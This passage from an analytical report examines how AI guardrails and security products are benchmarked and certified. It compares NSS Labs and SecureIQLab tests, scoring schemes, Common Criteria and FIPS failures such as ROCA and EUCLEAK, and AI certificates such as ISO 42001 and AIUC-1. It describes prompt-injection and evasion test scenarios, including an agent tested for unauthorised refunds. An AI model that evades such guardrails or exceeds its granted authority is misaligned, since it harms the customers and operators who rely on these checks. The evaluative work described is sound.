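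A less flattering explanation is that a vendor that can already advertise 100% has little to gain from a harder test and a good deal to lose. Outsiders can't tell how much this mattered, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an absent product is bad, but the buyer still can't compare it with the others. Any test that vendors can leave freely has this weakness, and licences that forbid publishing benchmarks make it harder for a lab to buy the missing products and test them anyway.

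### What the labs have achieved

In November 2025 the relaunched NSS Labs published tests of seven firewalls for CyberRatings.org, a non-profit that offers the results free. The tests used 3,326 exploits (attacks on known software flaws), 11,311 pieces of malware and 6,481 harmless samples. They also used 5,752 evasions, which disguise an attack by changing how it travels over the network. The firewalls' overall security scores ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%.

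Most of the products caught over 99% of undisguised exploits and malware, but they differed widely in how well they resisted disguised exploits. On that measure, Fortinet's firewall scored 60%, Cisco's 40% and Palo Alto Networks' 0%, and all three received a "Caution" rating. Check Point, Juniper and Versa received a "Recommended" rating.

These harsh scores are closer to the real risk than a simple average would be, because an attacker needs only one disguise that works and can then reuse it for many different exploits. Cisco and Fortinet each failed on only one technique, and with simple averaging over the 53 categories of evasion, a product that failed in one category would have scored 98%. For guardrails, a good average would likewise hide the one disguise that got most attacks past nearly every system in BELLS-O.

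Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet wrote fixes and asked for a new test. On 25 November, 20 days after the first results, NSS Labs raised both products to "Recommended". Cisco's rating had not changed by then. The published results clearly sped up the fixes, though the vendors might have found the flaws eventually. Every customer who installed the updates benefited, including those who had never read the report.

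The second test was easier in one respect, because vendors already knew which evasions they had failed on in the first. It showed that they had fixed those evasions, but new ones would have better tested whether the products had improved more generally. The ratings also won't stay accurate indefinitely, because according to NSS Labs, vendors have been fixing evasions since 2007 and later breaking those fixes when they add complex features.

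The products also differed in their false alarm rates. Cisco's firewall handled only 80% of the harmless samples correctly, while the firewalls from Palo Alto Networks, Versa and Fortinet each handled more than 99% correctly.

### SecureIQLab's plan for testing guardrails

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) applies this kind of testing to guardrails. The lab, based in Austin, Texas, considered 18 products for the comparison, including products from Check Point, F5, Palo Alto Networks, Google and Cloudflare. AWS, Microsoft and CrowdStrike are not on the list.

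The plan has 32 scenarios:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the input | 8 | prompt injection, card numbers in a message, floods of requests |
| Harmful output | 13 | another user's data, toxic content, invented citations |
| Attacks through retrieved documents | 3 | hidden instructions, false information meant to sway a decision |
| Harmless requests | 8 | security training material, order numbers that resemble passwords, very long contracts |

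The eight harmless scenarios are a strength because many advertised figures leave out false alarms. But all eight deliberately resemble attacks, so the false-positive rate will probably be higher than on a buyer's ordinary traffic. The airline from the earlier example would learn how a guardrail handles a customer who pastes in a 16-digit booking number, but not how many customers it would block each day.

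SecureIQLab's attack scenarios follow OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, but none covers the list's supply-chain risk. The lab also leaves out standalone firewalls for AI agents. One scenario checks whether a product stops unsafe actions by a plug-in, but the lab says it doesn't assess how well the product controls an agent as a whole.

The test runs in this order:

1. The lab builds applications around a language model and fills them with artificial data. Some of the data are made-up secrets, whose appearance in an answer would prove a leak. Each vendor's product gets its own separate environment.
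2. It installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, without custom rules or tuning, and discloses any exceptions. Vendors can comment on the configuration before the main test.
3. It checks that everything works, using a few simple attacks.
4. It runs each test case several times. Scripts carry out most of the volume, and human red teamers look for less predictable ways past the product.
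5. Vendors see their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them.
6. The lab publishes a report on each product and a comparison.

Letting vendors check the settings beforehand should prevent a repeat of the Falcon mistake. Using default settings also makes it harder for vendors to tune their products for the test, and it shows what a busy customer is likely to get. But given the advice in its evaluation guide, Lakera could reasonably object if the lab used Lakera's strict default policy, and a rival could object if the lab didn't.

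Human red teamers can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks would miss, but if they adapt their attacks to each product, the products no longer face the same test. If testers reported the scripted and human results separately, buyers could use the scripted results to compare products and the human results to see how each product holds up against a determined attacker.

#### How the scoring works

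SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without logging, 25% for one it logs but lets through, and 0% for one it neither blocks nor logs. Before any weighting of the scenarios, this is the same as:

score = ¾ × (share of attacks blocked) + ¼ × (share of attacks logged)

Very different products can therefore get the same score:

| Product | Blocked | Logged | Score | Attacks let through, of 1,000 |
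|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything, logs nothing | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0 |
| Blocks and logs three quarters, misses the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% | 250 |
| Blocks two thirds, logs everything | 66.7% | 100% | 75% | 333 |

If each attack could send out a fraudulent refund, the airline would much prefer the first product. A company with staff who watch the alerts and can reverse a mistake within minutes might prefer the third. SecureIQLab has good reason to value logs, because without them a customer can't investigate an attack or even know that it happened. But a single score depends on how much weight the lab gives logging, and buyers may weigh it differently.

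The problem is smaller for high scores. A product that scores 97% must have blocked at least 96% of the attacks, regardless of what it logged. A product that scores 75% could have blocked anywhere from two thirds of the attacks to all of them.

The four outcomes all describe attacks, and SecureIQLab doesn't explain how it scores the eight harmless scenarios. If all 32 scenarios counted equally and letting a harmless request through earned full marks, a product that blocked and logged everything would score 24 out of 32, again 75%, although nobody could use it. SecureIQLab also plans to weight the scenarios by risk but doesn't give the weights. Buyers should therefore look in the final report for separate figures for the share of attacks blocked, the share logged, and the false-positive rate.

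#### Opt-outs

The lab lets a vendor opt out only if the product is outside the test's scope, the product isn't generally available yet, or the lab decides that publishing the result would not serve the public interest. A vendor can't opt out just because it dislikes its score. This is stricter than MITRE's approach, which lets vendors decline to take part.

The last ground is vague, though, and vendors can still apply after seeing their results, until the dispute period ends. If the lab agrees at that stage, it lists the product as "Tested, not published". This at least shows readers that a result exists, but they would learn more if the lab also published its reason for withholding it.

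#### Who pays

SecureIQLab pays for the comparison and says that taking part doesn't influence the scores. It then sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. It did the same with its March 2026 comparison of 12 cloud firewalls, offering vendors reprints and badge licences.

Vendors advertise such results heavily. Palo Alto Networks' *99.07% vault vs. 64.55% screen door* contrasts the company's score in the cloud firewall test with the average firewall's. It also advertises a 100% block rate against advanced evasion techniques, a few months after NSS Labs gave another of the company's firewalls 0% for resisting disguised exploits. Both results could be accurate, since the labs tested different products with different evasions, and Palo Alto Networks released its fix in between. But a buyer who saw only one of them would have a very incomplete view of how well the company's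 firewalls resist evasion.

In an advertisement in CIO's *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report*, Akamai uses SecureIQLab's 2025 test of web application firewalls to claim that it beat AWS by 109%. If scores can't exceed 100%, this must be a relative difference, and AWS scored below 48%. The lab's actual scores would be much easier to understand.

SecureIQLab also does commissioned tests, in which a vendor pays the lab to test its product. F5 hired the lab to assess its AI Guardrails, which are also on the list for the public comparison. F5 reports that the product blocked 19,356 of the 19,679 attacks the lab sent, or 98.36%. This is better evidence than an internal benchmark because an outside lab did the counting and the numbers are specific. To judge the product, a buyer would also need the false-positive rate from the same run, the settings, and an assurance that F5 would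 have had to publish a bad result.

In another SecureIQLab evaluation, protection against attacks on language models rose from 19% to 97% when F5 added AI Guardrails to its web application firewall. Ordinary web firewalls aren't designed to stop such attacks, so a free guardrail would have been a more demanding comparison. By June, F5 was citing the evaluation's 97.09% total score in a product launch (CXO Insight Middle East, *F5 enhances WAAP Security with advanced AI protection*, 2026).

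F5 may have learned from the commissioned tests what kinds of attack SecureIQLab uses, which would give it an advantage over rivals that never hired the lab, though none of this shows that the lab favours F5. SecureIQLab could reduce that advantage by using new cases in the public comparison and naming the vendors that have paid it for other work.

#### Have the results appeared?

AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date for SecureIQLab's AI security comparison, but it is unclear whether the comparison has come out. On 17 July, AMTSO (2026) reported a backlog of overdue tests from the labs it tracks. SecureIQLab published its new comparison of 12 web application firewalls on 3 August, according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026).

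AMTSO's *SecureIQLab XDR CyberRisk Validation Q3 2023* (2025) gives May 2025 as the publication date for a test the lab announced in June 2023, a delay of nearly two years. A delay that long would matter more for guardrails because they change so quickly.

### NSS Labs' method for AI products

NSS Labs released a method for testing guardrails in April 2026 (NSS Labs, 2026). It covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks, logging and speed. Unlike SecureIQLab, NSS Labs makes the security of agents and their tool calls one of the main areas. AMTSO has also drafted guidelines for testing the security of AI agents, which were open for public comment until 20 July.

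SecureIQLab runs one set of scenarios and produces a scorecard, while NSS Labs tests each product on the features its vendor publicly documents and doesn't aim to name a single winner. The NSS Labs method is fairer to a specialised tool, such as a detector that only looks for prompt injections. But a vendor could avoid a difficult test by not documenting the feature, so a buyer has to check what the lab tested before comparing scores.

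NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance. It plans to use hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but that number, like CrowdStrike's count of techniques, means little without a result for each distinct kind of attack.

Vendors have had some influence on this work. AWS, F5 and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported a white paper on guardrail testing that NSS Labs published in March (Knowles, 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*). The paper recommends independent, adversarial tests and encourages buyers to ask who tested a product and under what conditions. This is good advice, and the vendors' engineers know a lot about how guardrails fail. But the test could favour what their products do well, as vendors' own benchmarks can. NSS Labs also invited comments on the method from buyers and vendors. Publishing those comments, and the changes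 it made in response, would let smaller vendors and buyers see whose advice it took.

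## What does security certification catch, and what does it miss?

Governments have run certification schemes for security products for decades. US federal agencies may use only encryption that has passed one. The schemes have stopped a lot of faulty cryptography from reaching customers, but they have also certified USB drives that anyone could unlock and chips with a flaw that went undetected in about 80 evaluations.

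These failures have four main causes. Some certificates covered too little of the product, and others covered an outdated version. In some cases nobody ran the test that would have found the flaw, and in others the people checking the product had reasons to be lenient.

### How a product gets a Common Criteria certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of almost any kind of computer product, in use since about 2000. As *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) and Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, describe it, an evaluation has four steps:

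1. The vendor writes a "security target". In it, the vendor defines what the lab will evaluate, which security functions the product has and how thoroughly the lab should examine them. Vendors usually start from a template for their type of product, such as smartcards.
2. The vendor gathers evidence that the product meets the security target, chooses an accredited lab and pays it.
3. The lab checks the evidence against the target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities.
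4. A government body, such as Germany's information security office, the BSI, reviews the lab's report and issues the certificate.

This can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A certificate applies to particular versions of a product in a particular configuration. For example, BSI (2026) certified a security chip from the German manufacturer Infineon. The certificate lists the exact chip models and revisions, and the lab that examined them. A maintenance report can extend the certificate to cover a small change to the chip, but a large change requires a new evaluation.

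A certificate like this for the airline's guardrail would have to specify the model's weights, its instructions and the threshold for blocking a message. If the airline loosened the threshold because customers complained, it would be running an uncertified configuration.

### What a higher level means

Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. At higher levels, the vendor has to supply more detailed evidence, and the lab tests more of the product and searches harder for vulnerabilities. But the vendor doesn't have to claim more at a higher level, so a high level means the lab looked closely at whatever claims the vendor put in the security target.

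Vendors can also write convenient assumptions into the target. The certification report for one network camera included the assumption that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the lab probably never tested the network interface. A version of Windows reached level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, according to a study that Janovsky and colleagues cite. A guardrail vendor could similarly assume that every document the AI reads is trustworthy. A lab could then examine the guardrail at the highest level without testing it against prompt injections hidden in documents such as customer letters.

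Buyers also misread results under the Orange Book, a US standard that predates Common Criteria, even though the National Security Agency evaluated products itself and no lab had a paying customer to please. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes a panelist's recollection of products rated C2, one of the Orange Book's levels: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

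Janovsky and colleagues tested whether products certified at higher assurance levels have fewer flaws. They collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, current and expired, and checked the products against a US government database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 of the certificates, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because many vulnerabilities never enter the database.

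On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between a product's certification level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is practically zero. The correlation between level and the average severity of those vulnerabilities was −0.28, a modest tendency for products at higher levels to have milder flaws. The extra scrutiny at higher levels may therefore have prevented some of the worst flaws.

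Another possible explanation is that simple products are easier to certify at a high level and may have milder flaws anyway. The researchers also had to leave out smartcards, which often have high-level certificates, because the smartcard industry seldom reports flaws to the database. The result is therefore weak evidence that a higher level makes a product safer, and it gives buyers little reason to expect fewer flaws.

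### FIPS 140 and its automated tests

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and store keys. As with Common Criteria, the vendor pays an accredited lab to test the module, and a government body, in this case NIST, issues the certificate. The standard has four levels, which differ largely in physical protection. From level 2 up, for example, a device must show signs of tampering if someone opens it.

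Part of the process is automatic. The lab requests test cases from a NIST server, runs the vendor's software on them and returns the results, which the server compares with the correct ones. This works well because a given message and key have exactly one correct encryption under AES, so the server can check thousands of cases without human judgement.

FIPS testing catches many mistakes. In an early survey, NIST reported that labs had found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules and in 88 of 332 tests of individual algorithms. Vendors had to fix these flaws before getting a certificate. NIST runs the programme, so it isn't a neutral judge of its value, and the totals don't show how serious the flaws were. But even if most were minor, customers would otherwise have received many products with faulty encryption.

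The automated tests only check whether a product follows the standard correctly. They can't find a weakness in the standard itself, so products containing Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA's suspect random number generator, could pass.

A regulator could use a similar server to test guardrails, sending held-out messages in each test. The difficult part would be deciding the right answers, because no formula determines whether a message is harmful. People would have to label the cases, and vendors could reasonably dispute some of the labels.

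### Flaws outside the certified part

In December 2009, the German security firm SySS reported a flaw in encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston. Several of the drives had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates. The user typed a password into a program on the computer, and if the password was right, the program sent the drive a string of characters that unlocked it.

Schneier explains in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* that the string was the same for every password and every drive of that type. SySS wrote a small tool that made the program send the string no matter what password was entered, and could then read all the data.

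In its first analysis, NIST placed the flaw in the software that authorised decryption, not in the module it had certified, according to Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Verbatim also stressed that the problem did not affect the drive's hardware. Both statements may have been accurate, but they did not help anyone who had lost a drive full of medical records. Kingston recalled the affected models, while Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates.

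The IBM 4758, a much more sophisticated product, had a similar problem. Banks used it to protect their most valuable keys. Its hardware was certified to FIPS 140 level 4, the highest level, and had layers of tamper-detecting mesh and sensors for temperature and X-rays. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains how an attacker could get the keys out without tampering with any of these protections.

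The software was supposed to release a strong, 112-bit key only after encrypting it with another strong key. An attacker with access to the device could have it make two weak, 56-bit keys and work them out by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. The software then let the attacker join the two weak keys into one strong key. The device would encrypt the bank's other keys with this key, and the attacker, who already knew it, could decrypt them all. The evaluators had not examined this software because it was outside the scope of the certificate.

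AI safety tooling has many points where a certificate's coverage can end. For example, a certifier could confirm that the findings of AWS's Automated Reasoning checks were correct, but an airline's own code could still ignore those findings and send a customer a refund. Buyers should therefore ask which steps between the customer's message and the payment the certificate covers.

### Flaws that nobody tested for

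Infineon is one of the largest makers of secure chips, which go into passports, bank cards and laptops. Researchers have found two serious flaws in its cryptographic software, ROCA in 2017 and EUCLEAK in 2024. In both cases, security certificates covered the flawed software.

#### ROCA

An RSA key is based on two large prime numbers, which the owner keeps secret. Their product is public, and the key is secure as long as nobody can work out the primes from the product. Finding large random primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software took a shortcut. According to Ansper and Buldas (2017), in *Attacks against RSA and its Implementations*, every prime *p* had the form

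*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*, a number that was the same on all chips. For the common 2,048-bit keys, *M* was the product of the first 126 primes. Only *k* and *a* varied, so the software used a tiny fraction of the possible primes.

There were still about 2²⁵⁴ possible values of *a*, far too many to try. But the researchers found that they could replace *M* with a smaller number that divides it, which left only about 2³⁴ values, or 17 billion. For each value, a method published in 1996 could find *k*, if it existed, in about a fifth of a second.

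*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimates that breaking a vulnerable 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing time, and a 1,024-bit key $40 to $80. An attacker would need only the public key, not physical access to the device. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there could be 100 to 1,000 times as many. Devices with the flaw had been certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria level 5 since at least 2012.

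Ansper and Buldas partly defend the certifiers. They argue that certification confirms that a product performs certain functions according to its specification, and that nobody knew of a weakness in such shortcuts when the labs examined these chips. That is a fair defence of a lab working through a list of known attacks. However, Nemec and colleagues found the flaw by studying the statistics of keys they had exported from smartcards. They didn't need to open a chip or see the code, so a lab could have done the same if anyone had thought of it.

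#### EUCLEAK

The second flaw affected products that use Infineon's software, including the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to log in securely. For each login, the device signs a message using a new secret number. Anyone who learns this number can calculate the device's permanent key for that account and make a working copy.

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) recovered the secret key from an Infineon chip used in YubiKeys by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals during one step of creating a signature. That step took slightly more or less time depending on a secret number. Infineon disguised the number by first multiplying it by a random value, but that value was short enough to guess. The attack requires a few minutes with the opened device, about €10,000 of equipment and up to a day of calculation. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because logging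 in without one is riskier.

Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for 14 years, during which the chips and their software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. All of these included vulnerability testing at one of the two highest grades. The labs knew that timing can reveal secrets, and they could read the source code, which Roche could not. But no one had published an attack of this kind on the particular algorithm Infineon used, and a 2020 paper described the algorithm as generally considered safe.

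The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw were probably not independent. If each had independently had even a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Many of the evaluations concerned successive versions of the same chip, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the same lab usually handles a product's re-evaluations. A lab that had already accepted a piece of software had little reason to start from scratch the next time.

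Outsiders can't easily check how independent the evaluations were, because labs usually keep their methods and results confidential. For a guardrail, one test by a new team with new attacks is probably more useful than several repeats of an old test.

Neither flaw shows that the certified chips were worse than uncertified ones. Roche needed two years of on-and-off work and special equipment to break the YubiKey, while a small program was enough to break the USB drives. But in both cases, the products were certified despite being vulnerable to an attack that the labs had not thought to try.

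### Certificates for old versions

After a vendor fixes a flaw, its certificate may still apply to the flawed version. Infineon had a working patch for EUCLEAK by July 2024, but as far as Roche knew, the patched software had not passed an evaluation when the attack became public in September. Until the patched software passed, a buyer who insisted on a certificate would have had to choose the version with the known flaw. Some products later had to be certified again with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Owners of older YubiKeys couldn't update their software.

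Maintenance reports are supposed to keep certificates current without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of them for products found to have a vulnerability after certification. One vendor used a report to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to ensure it stayed switched off. Several vendors argued that a vulnerability was outside the certificate's scope but gave their reasons only in a confidential document.

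A certificate can also depend on older certificates for its components, which makes it hard to trace who a flaw affects. In June 2017 an Austrian company sent a warning about ROCA to all EU governments. The warning named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards used a different Infineon chip with the same software, so the Estonian government did not realise the cards were vulnerable. It found out in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

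The information was public, but few people would have known where to look. For instance, the title of a certification report from BSI (2017) gives the exact version number of the affected software. A search of the official website for that number found 32 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues' tool linked 16 certificates to ROCA and found another 119 that refer to those, though some of these products may not be vulnerable. Buyers of guardrails could have the same difficulty if several vendors build their products on the same open model without disclosing it. A list of components with version numbers would make it much easier to trace a flaw.

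Murdoch and colleagues point out that the US Defense Department received a sensible proposal in 1970, in a report on military computers. The proposal was to certify the design first, then each installation, including how its operators run it, and to recertify from time to time. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 mainly cover the design.

For guardrails, the other two steps matter at least as much. Waibl and colleagues measured changes in Lakera Guard within about six months, so a year-long evaluation could be out of date before the certificate was issued. A faster scheme would have to rerun an automatic test after every update and reserve the expensive human examination for major changes.

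### Labs and certifiers with reasons to be lenient

Under both schemes the vendor chooses and pays the lab, so it will prefer one that asks fewer questions and finishes sooner. Governments try to prevent this by licensing the labs and reviewing their reports. But in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no lab that had ever lost its licence, and labs with high standards complained to them about losing business.

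They also describe a case where the government review never took place. The Ingenico i3300 was a terminal on which shoppers typed their bank card PINs. The standard required such terminals to detect or resist any device added to record PINs. Murdoch and colleagues showed that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment in the back had room for the recording device. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

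The researchers asked for the certification report, which should have been public, but were refused. They couldn't even find out which lab had tested the terminal. A licensed lab had evaluated it, but no government body had been involved. The British banks' association, APACS, called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", which was true, but most buyers could hardly have been expected to know that "evaluated" didn't mean "certified".

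Bank customers who lost money had no say in the certification process. When they disputed a payment, banks cited certification as evidence that the customer must have been careless or dishonest, often without disclosing the report. A company with a certified guardrail could make the same argument against someone harmed by an AI agent, so victims and courts also need access to the full report.

#### The TRUSTe seal

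A lenient certifier can miss bad products and even attract them. In the 2000s, websites could display a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor to compare sites with and without the seal among more than 500,000 popular sites. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

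In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman explains this as a version of the lemons problem. A seal helps a dubious site much more than an honest, well-known one, so dubious sites are keener to apply. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, most of them get certified. The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

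TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It replied that on average 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had first had to make changes. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, then out of every 100 applicants, TRUSTe would have rejected 12 untrustworthy sites and certified about 5 more. It would have stopped most of the untrustworthy sites, but the group it certified would still have been less trustworthy than average because so many untrustworthy sites had applied.

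A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly, so a site could honour its privacy policy and still be untrustworthy in other ways. But visitors who saw a seal with the word "trust" on it probably didn't make that distinction. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Although the seal was a poor reason to trust a site, it wasn't much of a reason to avoid one, since just over 5% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure.

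#### The accusations against Delve

Many software vendors show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's security controls. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies collect the evidence for both.

In March 2026, *Delve*, by an anonymous writer called deepdelver, accused the company Delve of selling fake compliance. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusation is that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without properly checking them. The anonymous writer also alleges that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place.

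Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports. IANS, a security research firm, treated the claims as unproven.

Even if Delve did nothing wrong, an auditor that gets most of its work through one software company has a reason to keep that company happy, and the company's customers want to pass quickly. IANS warns that if certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. A buyer who receives such an audit report can at least ask who did the audit, how the vendor found the auditor and what the auditor tested itself.

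### What happens when companies can't choose their auditors

Critics of certification often object that the vendor pays for it. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat is the best evidence on how much this matters and what to do about it. Gujarat required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as vendors choose and pay testing labs.

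Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned the auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
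- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors didn't know which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

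These results support the critics, because the auditors had evidently been able to measure pollution correctly all along. But they also show that the problem can be fixed without getting rid of private auditors. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements accounted for most of the improvement. Central payment alone might achieve much less than the full package.

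A regulator could use the same package for guardrails. It could collect fees from vendors, assign each product to a lab at random and have a second lab repeat some of the tests with new cases. This would work best for error rates, which two labs can measure and compare, and less well for claims such as "makes your AI safe", which have no agreed measurement.

Factories also had a reason to act on honest reports, since the regulator could fine them or shut them down. Honest reports on guardrails would change little if nobody acted on them. The new system would not have caught ROCA or EUCLEAK either, unless a randomly chosen lab had thought of a test that the others had not.

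## What do today's AI certificates attest?

Vendors of AI safety tooling can now buy certificates specific to AI. Most attest to how an organisation manages its work with AI. A few schemes also test a particular product, but none of the schemes described here gives buyers a guardrail's detection rate.

### Certificates for a management system

In December 2023 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, put someone in charge, keep records and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation decides which apply and justifies any it leaves out.

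The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then check how well it works in practice. Bright Defense's *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?* describes the second stage, in which auditors review evidence, take samples and interview people. At a guardrail vendor, an auditor might pick one release from the past year, ask for its test report and check that the right manager approved it.

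One of the controls requires the company to define how it tests its AI systems and to set the criteria they must meet. Suppose one vendor requires its guardrail to detect 95% of attacks and another requires only 50%. If both run their tests, record the results and meet their own criteria, both can get the certificate, though a good auditor might question the 50%. This design is sensible for a standard that hospitals, banks and software companies all use, since no single error rate would suit them all. But it means the auditor checks whether the vendor tested the guardrail, rather than testing it independently.

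AuditXYZ's online guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System*, puts the typical cost of certification at $30,000 to $200,000 and the time needed at 4 to 12 months. Certified organizations then undergo yearly surveillance audits and a full recertification every three years.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), governs the certifiers. It sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, how long an audit should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, says auditors need specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. The rules add to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for all certifiers of management systems, which forbids them to work as consultants on such systems. These rules should make auditors better at judging a vendor's records, but they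 don't require auditors to test the guardrail with prompt injections.

### AIUC-1: tests of a particular agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes how certification works. Outside AIUC-accredited auditors assess the controls around one identified agent. AIUC itself attacks the agent in recurring tests, reviews the auditors' material and issues the certificate.

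The standard calls for tests at least every three months. They cover prompt injections and jailbreaks, harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls. AIUC's example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund fits the airline's assistant well. The auditor would look for evidence that the agent can use only approved tools, that refunds have a limit and that a log records every tool call. The tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

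This is much closer to what the airline wants to know than an ISO 42001 audit, but it still doesn't measure the guardrail. AIUC-1's requirements set no pass mark, such as a maximum share of successful attacks, and the tests cover the whole agent. Suppose the tester sends 100 attacks, the underlying model refuses 90 of them, and the guardrail stops 7 of the other 10. The agent has resisted 97% of the attacks, but the guardrail stopped only 70% of those the model didn't refuse. An airline that bought the same guardrail for a weaker model would get a worse result.

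AIUC-1's requirement on input filters is to connect a moderation tool and set its thresholds. Evaluating the filter's accuracy, false positives and false negatives is only on a separate list of things companies "may" do. Another requirement is to limit public disclosure of technical details that could help attackers, with performance metrics given as one example. A vendor could cite that as a reason not to publish its error rates, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

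The scheme's main weakness may be its incentives. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. The vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. According to Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, AIUC also helps applicants fix gaps before it tests them. Schellman itself assesses applicants but doesn't advise them.

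AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents cause harm. The argument is reasonable, but would be stronger if AIUC published how much of each loss it bears. The incentive, like insurance in general, also works better for frequent losses than for rare ones. To its credit, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and writes that a certificate should never replace the customer's own judgement.

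Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC is now working with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports, on a certification for AI systems and agents. The partnership could give the scheme more outside oversight, depending on how much say the AICPA has over the tests.

Some holders are careful about what the certificate means. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG said that the certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks", CFO Dive reported. KPMG obtained the certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice, so it is not evidence about the firm's other agents.

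### Other schemes

HITRUST, best known for certifying the security of health-care companies, introduced an AI security certification in late 2024. An outside assessor checks up to 44 additional controls around an AI system, such as access rights and protection of training data, and HITRUST reviews the work. In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance extended its STAR registry, which lists Lakera Guard, to AI. The first level of STAR for AI is again a questionnaire that companies fill in themselves. The second level adds an ISO 42001 certificate, so it relies largely on the same audit as that certificate.

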